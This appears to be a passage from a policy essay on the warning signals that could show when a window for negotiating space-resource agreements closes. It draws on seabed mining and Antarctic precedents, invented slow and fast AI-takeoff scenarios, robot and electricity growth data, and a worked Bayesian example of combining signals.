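| Year | Signal | Years without commercial mining, to the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | An American company, Deepsea Ventures, claims exclusive rights to a site in the Pacific | 52 |
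| 1978 | A consortium lifts about 800 tonnes of nodules from roughly five kilometers down | 48 |
| 1980 | The United States passes a licensing law | 46 |
| 1984 | The United States issues exploration licenses to four consortia | 42 |
| 2001 | The International Seabed Authority signs its first exploration contracts | 25 |

The most impressive piece of mining hardware, a huge ship called the *Glomar Explorer*, was actually built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The Central Intelligence Agency paid for the ship, which went to sea in 1974 under the cover story that the businessman Howard Hughes had built it to mine nodules. The story was believable because so many people already expected mining, and the ship made mining look closer than it was.

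Formal negotiations began in 1973 and ended in 1982 with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the convention, an International Seabed Authority would control mining beyond national waters, share the proceeds and run a mining enterprise of its own. It would also cap production and could make companies sell their technology to the enterprise. The Reagan administration objected to these terms and to the possibility that other states would later amend the rules without American consent. The United States voted against the convention and refused to sign it.

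By then, the companies' spending had affected the terms. A resolution adopted with the convention gave special rights to "pioneer investors" that had spent at least $30 million before 1983, including priority at sites they had already explored. Companies that had not sold any metal received protected positions because they had invested before the rules were final. This is a mild form of what Elvis and Milligan fear for space.

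Mining still did not start. Metal prices fell, mines on land remained cheaper, and nobody could show that collecting nodules from that depth would pay. Meanwhile, mostly developing countries were ratifying the convention, and it would soon take effect without most of the industrial states whose money and technology it needed. From 1990 the UN Secretary-General held informal talks on the disputed rules. An agreement in 1994 removed the production limits and the forced sale of technology, and guaranteed the United States an influential seat if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined. The American government signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

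This left the American law of 1980 in force, and President Trump used it in April 2025 when he ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters. The Metals Company applied within days. *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the government planned to start issuing permits within months. In *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity says that The Metals Company's exploration application was the first certified under Trump and that several others are pending. The center is one of the groups suing to overturn the certification, arguing that officials did not release documents the public had a right to see. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports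 that another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early check in June.

The government has also acted in its own waters, where the international authority has no jurisdiction. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that the government awarded exploration leases in November 2026, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, an area nearly the size of Greece. At about 19 cents an acre, a company can afford to leave the leases unused for years, so they are weak evidence of when mining will start.

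The signals of the 1970s and 1980s were false alarms about mining. The American law of 1980 allowed commercial mining from 1988, but none had begun 38 years later. The signals were more accurate as warnings that a deal would become harder to reach. The companies' home countries resisted the treaty rules written in 1982, and the biggest of them never joined the treaty. Whether the new American applications are another false alarm will depend on whether anyone can sell nodules at a profit, which a license does not guarantee.

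### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside the territorial claims of seven countries and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes, but did not mention minerals. Around 1970, companies began asking governments about prospecting. In 1973 a scientific drilling ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea, and the oil crisis later that year made even remote deposits seem attractive. The treaty's members agreed in 1977 to hold off on mining while they worked on rules.

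Talks on those rules began in 1982 and produced a minerals convention in 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict conditions, with a commission deciding which areas to open. It could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim approved it. In 1989 Australia and France, which both had claims, announced that they would not join and called for a complete ban. Two oil spills that year, one from an Argentine ship in Antarctica and the other from the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska, had helped turn public opinion against the convention. In 1991 the treaty's members signed a protocol that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

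Very few of the signals seen in the seabed case appeared in Antarctica. Companies made inquiries and scientists found gas, but nobody staked a claim to a deposit, built a mine or obtained a licence to run one. The first signs of interest came nearly two decades before the minerals convention, but they were false alarms about mining, which has still not happened there.

In 1956 and 1957, the United States built its South Pole station where most of the territorial claims meet, one of the most provocative sites on the continent. The Antarctic Treaty followed two years later. During the minerals talks in the 1980s, more countries set up research stations, partly because a country needed a serious research program to get a vote. The number of voting members rose from 14 to 20 between 1981 and 1987. About ten countries now have stations on King George Island, which has ice-free ground and is easy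 to reach.

This suggests that a base on a scarce site need not end the chance of a deal. In Antarctica, countries could get into the negotiations by occupying ground. But the Antarctic Treaty created that incentive by linking a base to a vote, and under it, nothing countries did while it was in force could strengthen a territorial claim. The Outer Space Treaty bans appropriation but has no such link. The link might be worth copying, since a government that wanted influence over lunar rules would then have a reason to build near others and take part in talks.

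### Early negotiation, late extraction

People who think the window is real can take some comfort from both cases. The prospect of mining led governments to negotiate long before anyone made money from it, and they reached agreements despite uncertainty and wrong predictions about when mining would begin. Diplomats were negotiating over seabed nodules in 1973, and mining them has still not been shown to be profitable.

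Agreement also seems to have been easier when governments knew less about who stood to gain from mining. In Antarctica nobody had found a deposit worth mining, so no government had to give up a particular oil field when it accepted the ban. On the seabed, by contrast, everyone knew which countries' companies had the best technology, and the hardest arguments were about technology and production limits. The two cases also differed in other ways, including public affection for Antarctica, so they can support this explanation but not prove it.

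The time the agreements took is less encouraging.

| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1973 | 1982 | 1994 |
| Revised seabed rules | 1990 | 1994 | 1994, provisionally |
| Antarctic minerals convention | 1982 | 1988 | Never |
| Antarctic mining ban | 1989 | 1991 | 1998 |

The four texts took a little over five years on average to negotiate, but the time needed also includes bringing an agreement into effect, and only the revised seabed rules were both negotiated and in effect within five years. This was possible because states agreed to apply them provisionally, before enough had ratified, which supports MacAskill's preference for interim rules. The Antarctic ban was also quick to draft, probably because a ban needs no royalties, inspectors or licensing commission. A full system for sharing resources is more like the 1982 convention,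 which took 21 years. If that is the right comparison and capacity doubles every year, a signal would have to come 21 doublings before the window closes, while industry is still about one two-millionth of the dangerous size.

Skeptics can argue that a bad agreement on space resources, or none at all, could be corrected later, because past deadlines moved and rules that looked final changed. Experts who knew the engineering well expected seabed mining in the 1980s, but the deadline kept moving. Governments tightened the Antarctic rules in 1991 and loosened the seabed rules in 1994, and in 2025 the United States set out to license mining outside the seabed system. The Antarctic ban can also be changed. Any voting member can call for a review conference from 2048, though the ban stays in place unless binding rules on mining replace it.

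These two cases may be misleading because extraction was not profitable in either. Offshore oil is a useful comparison. In 1945 President Truman unilaterally declared that the United States controlled the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to its coast. Two years later a company drilled a productive well out of sight of land in the Gulf of Mexico. By 1958 other countries had made similar claims and a UN convention had accepted the principle as international law. No government has seriously tried to reverse it. The case suggests that early claims tend to last when extraction works, although the shelf was easier to divide than the Moon because each coastal state could take the part next to its own shore.

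### Why a self-growing industry might be different

Seabed mining stalled because a company has to sell its nickel for more than it costs to collect, in competition with mines on land. A lunar industry that mostly built more of its own factories would depend on outside money only at the beginning, when someone would have to pay for the seed factory and its imports. After that, it would use most of its metal to expand, so a fall in the price of nickel on Earth would not slow it down.

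A space resource industry would also grow much faster than seabed mining has. A consortium lifted about 800 tonnes of nodules in a 1978 test, and The Metals Company lifted about 3,000 tonnes in a 2022 test, which is slightly less than two doublings in 44 years. States took 12 years to replace the seabed rules of 1982, and they could wait that long because nothing had happened on the seabed in the meantime. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 4,000-fold in 12 years, and its owner would return to negotiations in a much stronger position.

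The 1994 revision of the seabed rules worked because each side still needed the other. Mining companies and their banks wanted a title that every country would recognize, while the new authority needed the industrial states' money and technology. A seabed miner also has to bring its cargo into a port, where a government can seize it or a buyer can refuse it. The owner of a lunar factory that needed nothing from Earth and sold little there would not be vulnerable in these ways. The Antarctic ban is an even less promising model for correcting mistakes later, because nobody was mining in Antarctica when the ban was agreed in 1991.

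None of this applies to the first lunar plants, which will probably sell oxygen or water to space agencies, depend on deliveries and run late, much as seabed mining has. The seabed record is therefore a good reason to discount the first licences and promised dates, but much weaker evidence about a factory that can copy most of its own machinery. Licence applications might show when such factories are coming, because an applicant normally has to explain what it will do with the material. An application to dig up thousands of tonnes of lunar soil to build more excavators, with no outside buyer, would have no precedent on the seabed or in Antarctica.

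## The order of the signals in a fast and in a slow takeoff

An application to mine the Moon to supply a factory that builds excavators could come ten years or only a few months before the window closes. The order of the signals is one of the few ways to tell which.

Two scenarios with invented dates illustrate this, though neither is a forecast. In both, the window closes when one party's lunar industry can keep growing without any deliveries from Earth.

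### A slow takeoff from 2027 to 2042

Suppose AI systems reach the level of human experts around 2030 and improve gradually after that, so people and machines have to learn lunar industry by trial and error. The first signal is spending, in 2027, when a space agency orders an extraction plant and a reactor to power it. Regular cargo landings begin in 2030 at 100 tonnes a year, and the tonnage doubles every two years. In 2031 a government grants the first license that keeps competitors out of a deposit.

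In 2032 a machine on the Moon makes its first oxygen from local soil, and in 2034 a plant runs for six months without a command from Earth. By 2036 the site makes its own frames, tanks and cables, so the cargo from Earth changes from whole machines to boxes of electronics. By 2038 the cargo is mostly bare chips. In 2042 the site starts making its own chips, and the window for space resource agreements closes.

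It would be hard to change this sequence much, because each step provides the money or the engineering knowledge needed for the next. An agency has to order a plant before landing it, and it learns which parts fail by running them on the Moon.

A five-year negotiation would have to begin by 2037, so every signal up to the change of cargo in 2036 would leave enough time. A full system for sharing resources might take much longer. At the 21-year pace of the Law of the Sea Convention, negotiators would have had to start in 2021. Opposition would also build from about 2032, when the owners of working plants would have a reason to resist sharing.

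### A fast takeoff from 2028 to 2032

Now suppose that by January 2028 AI systems do nearly all the research at one leading AI company, and that much better systems soon follow. By mid-2028 these systems can control robots well enough for most factory work. Customers order more robots than the world can make, so car makers convert their plants to make robots. By January 2030 robots do most of the work of building robots, and output doubles every few months.

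Nothing unusual has happened in space yet. The leader can test mining machines in vacuum chambers on Earth, where a technician or another robot can fix them. In January 2031 the leader books every available heavy rocket. In April a set of machines in a chamber builds a working copy of itself. The first cargoes land on the Moon in July, and by October a plant there is extracting oxygen and making parts for a second plant. In January 2032 the site starts making chips in a compact plant shipped from Earth, and the window closes.

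In the fast scenario, the signals in space all arrive within 12 months, compared with 15 years in the slow one. A self-copying factory works on Earth before anyone has extracted oxygen on the Moon, so an observer waiting for the lunar demonstration would miss the earlier signal on Earth.

A five-year negotiation would have to start in January 2027, a year before the first signal. A four-year negotiation, like the one on the revised seabed rules, could finish just in time if it began when AI took over AI research. A two-year negotiation, like the one on the Antarctic ban, could start as late as January 2030. In the four-year and two-year cases, states would have to apply the result without waiting for ratification.

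Other ways of restraining a leader also become less effective over time. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two economic blocs competing in AI on Earth. In runs where the leader's income would otherwise have reached 100 times the follower's, Sytsma had the follower respond once the gap was fivefold. Even strong restrictions on chips and infrastructure prevented the hundredfold gap within 20 years in only about 12 percent of runs where AI accelerated its own improvement, compared with 93 percent of runs where it did not.

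Those percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for very uncertain quantities, so they are not probabilities of real events. The difference between them is still large enough to take seriously. Sytsma advises governments to watch whether feedback loops are getting stronger, as well as whether AI passes particular milestones.

### AI research as the first signal

In a fast takeoff, the first feedback loop to matter is AI improving AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a simple test for this loop, which is whether doubling research effort with the same number of chips at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling of AI researchers makes the next one possible, until the loop reaches some other limit. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that the test is met, but this remains uncertain.

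Outsiders cannot measure this directly, but they can test how well AI does parts of the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. In each of eight research tasks, a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts used the same agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip.

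A model's score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. The scores of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If this continued for a year, efficiency would rise 16-fold. The statistical uncertainty is wide, from 1.7 to 5.0 months per doubling, so the rise could be anywhere from about fivefold to more than 130-fold. The same experiments showed much slower growth when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring how soon the models got there. By that measure, the doubling time was 14.6 months, or a rise of about 77 percent a year, with no sign of acceleration.

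The speed at which models reach good results is therefore improving much faster than the quality of their results. Faster gains in quality would be more worrying, because a runaway loop presumably needs discoveries that people would not have made soon anyway. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such discoveries in the 540 submissions they classified, none of which contained a component that was new to the research literature.

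The tasks were also unusually easy to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. They also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it would be a mistake to treat the new date as a deadline.

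### From software to mines and machines

Faster thinking speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If AI can shorten a share p of the work and does that share s times faster, then

speedup of the whole project = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Suppose a lunar reactor takes four years to develop, two for design and two for building and testing. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the project still takes just over two years, because building and testing take as long as before.

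Scoring an entry in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes. AI can't shorten a six-month endurance test unless a simulation can replace it, and a good simulation needs measurements that hardly anyone has made. AI could help by running many tests at once if the team had enough chambers and test machines.

Robot production has physical limits too. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Existing makers of precision gearboxes could supply enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, a limit that output would reach in two and a half years at that rate. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

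The six-month doubling is weak evidence of a takeoff, because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Four-legged robots, which already do inspection and security work, are a better guide. Makers produced about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months.

If demand for useful humanoid robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Production in a fast takeoff could exceed their figures, but probably not until the first wave of new factories had opened.

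After that, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated this rate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and all output went into further growth, the economy would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to consumers, doubling would take 20 months.

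The calculation uses 2017 production methods, so it needs no new inventions and does not depend on a software explosion. Forethought's estimate is similar, but both describe an economy that already has the robots it needs. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because robots and the tools to make them are scarce at the start. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

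Electricity growth could therefore help an observer check whether a software boom has reached industry. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, far above the few percent that is normal in rich countries. Power stations are also hard to hide. If AI research accelerated sharply while electricity and robot output grew at their old rates, alarm about space would be premature.

An even earlier sign may come from existing factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides an industrial explosion into three phases: AI directing human workers, machines that copy themselves, and manufacturing with atomic precision. In the first phase, a factory might produce much more with the same staff and machines, so productivity figures would rise before anyone had built many robots.

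None of these models describes the Moon, where a factory has no nearby suppliers and any part it lacks must come by rocket. A one-year doubling time on Earth would show that somebody had the robots for a lunar industry, but that industry could grow more slowly.

### The two cases compared

This table gives warning times for the two invented scenarios, counted back from 2042 in the slow case and January 2032 in the fast one.

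| Signal | Reading if slow | Warning if slow | Reading if fast | Warning if fast | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Expert level around 2030, then gradual gains | 12 years | AI does nearly all AI research, and results improve faster and faster | 4 years | Tests that are easy to check; unreleased models |
| Robots and electricity | Steady growth over many years | No clear starting date | Robot output doubles within months; electricity within about 4 years | 2 to 3.5 years | Booms in consumer robots or data centers |
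| Spending on space industry | Signed orders for plants and reactors | 15 years | Prepaid launches and purchases of suppliers | 1 year | Promises that nobody funds |
| Launch and landed mass | Landings double every two years | 12 years | The whole heavy fleet switches to lunar cargo | 6 to 12 months | Internet and data-center satellites |
| Extraction on the Moon | First oxygen, then a six-month run | 8 to 10 years | Works soon after landing | 3 months | Short runs with a lot of human help |
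| Partial factories | Cargo shrinks from machines to electronics | 6 years | A complete copy in a chamber on Earth | 9 months | Closure measured only by mass |
| Legal acts | An exclusive license, then safety zones | About 11 years | A late application, or none | Less than a year | Licenses that cost little and lead nowhere |

In a fast takeoff, robots and electricity are the only physical signals that give more than a year of warning. Observers can also measure them without an AI company's cooperation, which makes them especially valuable even though they don't directly measure activity in space.

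The world might not follow either scenario. Software could advance quickly while factories lagged by a decade, and the readings would then be fast in the first row and slow in all the others. One fast reading therefore would not prove a fast takeoff.

### Updating on several signals at once

A reader who has seen some of these signals needs a way to combine them. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

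new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if the fast case is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the fast case is false.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an observer starts by giving a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the fast case, in which the window closes within five years. Then orders for robots surge, gearbox makers report a surge too, and several companies start building robot factories.

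| Signal | Chance if fast | Chance if not | Ratio on its own | Ratio given the signals above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in robot orders | 60 percent | 15 percent | 4 | 4 |
| Surge in gearbox orders | 60 percent | 20 percent | 3 | 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06 |
| New robot factories | 60 percent | 20 percent | 3 | 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2 |

An observer who treated the signals as independent would multiply the odds of the fast case by 4, 3 and 3, or 36 in total. The odds would rise from 1:9 to 36:9, and the probability from 10 to 80 percent.

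That counts much of the same evidence three times. Once customers have ordered many robots, gearbox orders have a 95 percent chance of rising in the fast case and a 90 percent chance otherwise. New factories are also likely either way. The correct multiplier is about 5.1, which raises the chance of the fast case to only 36 percent.

A signal with a different cause would add more than a fourth report about robot parts, which would barely change the chance of the fast case. Suppose a company then starts selling a chip plant small enough to ship to the Moon, which has a 20 percent chance of happening in the fast case and a 4 percent chance otherwise. If this is independent of the demand for robots, the chance of the fast case rises from 36 to 74 percent.

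The absence of a signal is also evidence. If robot orders had not surged, the ratio would have been 40 ÷ 85, and the chance of the fast case would have fallen from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

The error matters when an action is expensive. Acting makes sense if

probability of the fast case > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided.

Opening talks on provisional rules might do a twentieth of the harm it could prevent, so a 10 percent chance that the talks were needed would justify them before any signal arrived. Freezing a country's own lunar program might do half the harm it could prevent, so it would be justified only if the chance were above 50 percent. The careless observer, at 80 percent, would therefore order a freeze that the careful observer, at 36 percent, would reject.

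Space signals are especially prone to double counting because so many of them depend on SpaceX's rockets, planned data centers and chip project. A change in the company's plans could move several indicators at once. A good test of whether two signals are separate is whether a single decision could have produced both.

### If growth on Earth settles the contest

Davidson has suggested that Earth has room for so much growth that one country could gain a decisive advantage without going to space. Sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 9,000 times the power that humanity uses, so capturing just 1 percent of it could let the economy double six times.

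Far fewer doublings might be enough. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output doubles its output twice before anyone else starts. Its output rises from 25 to 100 while everyone else's stays at 75, which gives it 57 percent of the total and puts it past Davidson's halfway threshold. At one doubling a year, it needs a two-year head start.

The weak point is the assumption that rivals make no progress. If the first doubling takes several years, as Binder expects, they have time to copy the leader. Davidson thinks they would by default, because American AI companies would help build robots in places like Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there.

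The LessWrong commenter who expects fewer leaks adds, in reply to Forethought, that if the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal rate, ideas would not spread 100 times faster to match. This seems right for secret designs but less so for robots that the leader's companies sell abroad, because buyers can take them apart or use them to make more.

Davidson's analysis includes an extreme case in which one company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and the contest would be over before the first lunar cargo landed. Davidson bet against such fast doubling right after AI first matches humans, but later judged it more plausible after a software explosion.

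If Davidson is right, it becomes more important to track AI research, robot output, electricity, each country's share of world output, and how quickly rivals copy new machines. Launch mass, lunar extraction and mining licenses would mostly show the winner making its lead permanent, when it would have little reason left to bargain.

Space may still matter to the long-term outcome. Stone guesses that competition on Earth will settle about 70 percent of it and competition for the Sun's energy about 30 percent. These are rough personal estimates, but anyone who accepts them has reason to keep watching the signals in space.

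One country could also lead in space while another leads on Earth. The podcast notes from Forethought suggest that SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of world launch capacity, and raise the question of whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Each country would then have something the other wanted, and the window might stay open longer. An observer should therefore record who leads on each signal, because rapid growth in robots and launches is less alarming when rival countries each lead in one than when a single country leads in both.

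### A builder that looks like a mining firm

The builder of a self-expanding industry could pass as an ordinary asteroid mining firm, which would also need excavators, refineries, repair robots and large solar panels. If someone noticed the builder making more panels from asteroid metal, it could say, truthfully at first, that they were for powering the mine.

Ivliev offers some support for this worry in a paper on why we see no alien civilizations. Ivliev expects advanced machine industry to be spread out and hard to detect, and argues that it could expand with only partial self-copying, supported by local repair and spare parts. The paper is a hypothesis about civilizations far older than ours, so it is weak evidence on whether a company could deceive its neighbors in the 2030s.

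The doubling time determines how long a builder would have to keep the secret. A builder that started with 100 tonnes and was noticed at 100,000 would have to hide ten doublings. With yearly doublings, engineers, insurers, suppliers and former employees would have to stay silent for ten years, which is hard to believe. Monthly doublings would shorten that to ten months, and an AI-run firm would have few employees who could talk. Stone's 20 percent estimate for concealment therefore seems too high for a slow takeoff and possibly too low for a fast one.

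A firm that wants to hide its progress can misstate its closure, its use of human labor or the purpose of a license, so signals that depend on its honesty become unreliable. Launches and the mass sent beyond Earth orbit remain reliable signals because other countries track rockets. Large purchases of gearboxes, chips and electricity are also fairly hard to hide, because the sellers know what they sold.

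Inspectors could catch a disguised factory by accounting for its material. If a mine dug up 50,000 tonnes, sold 5,000 and left 35,000 as waste, the missing 10,000 tonnes probably became machinery. This works only if the owner allows inspections, so a refusal would itself be a signal. But an honest mining firm might also refuse, to protect its trade secrets.

AI research is the easiest of the early signals to hide. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models that companies had made generally available. If a company kept its best model private for nine months while efficiency doubled every three months, that model would be eight times as efficient as anything outsiders could test. In the fast scenario, the surge in robot orders in mid-2028 would then be the first sign that other governments saw, six months after AI had taken over the research.
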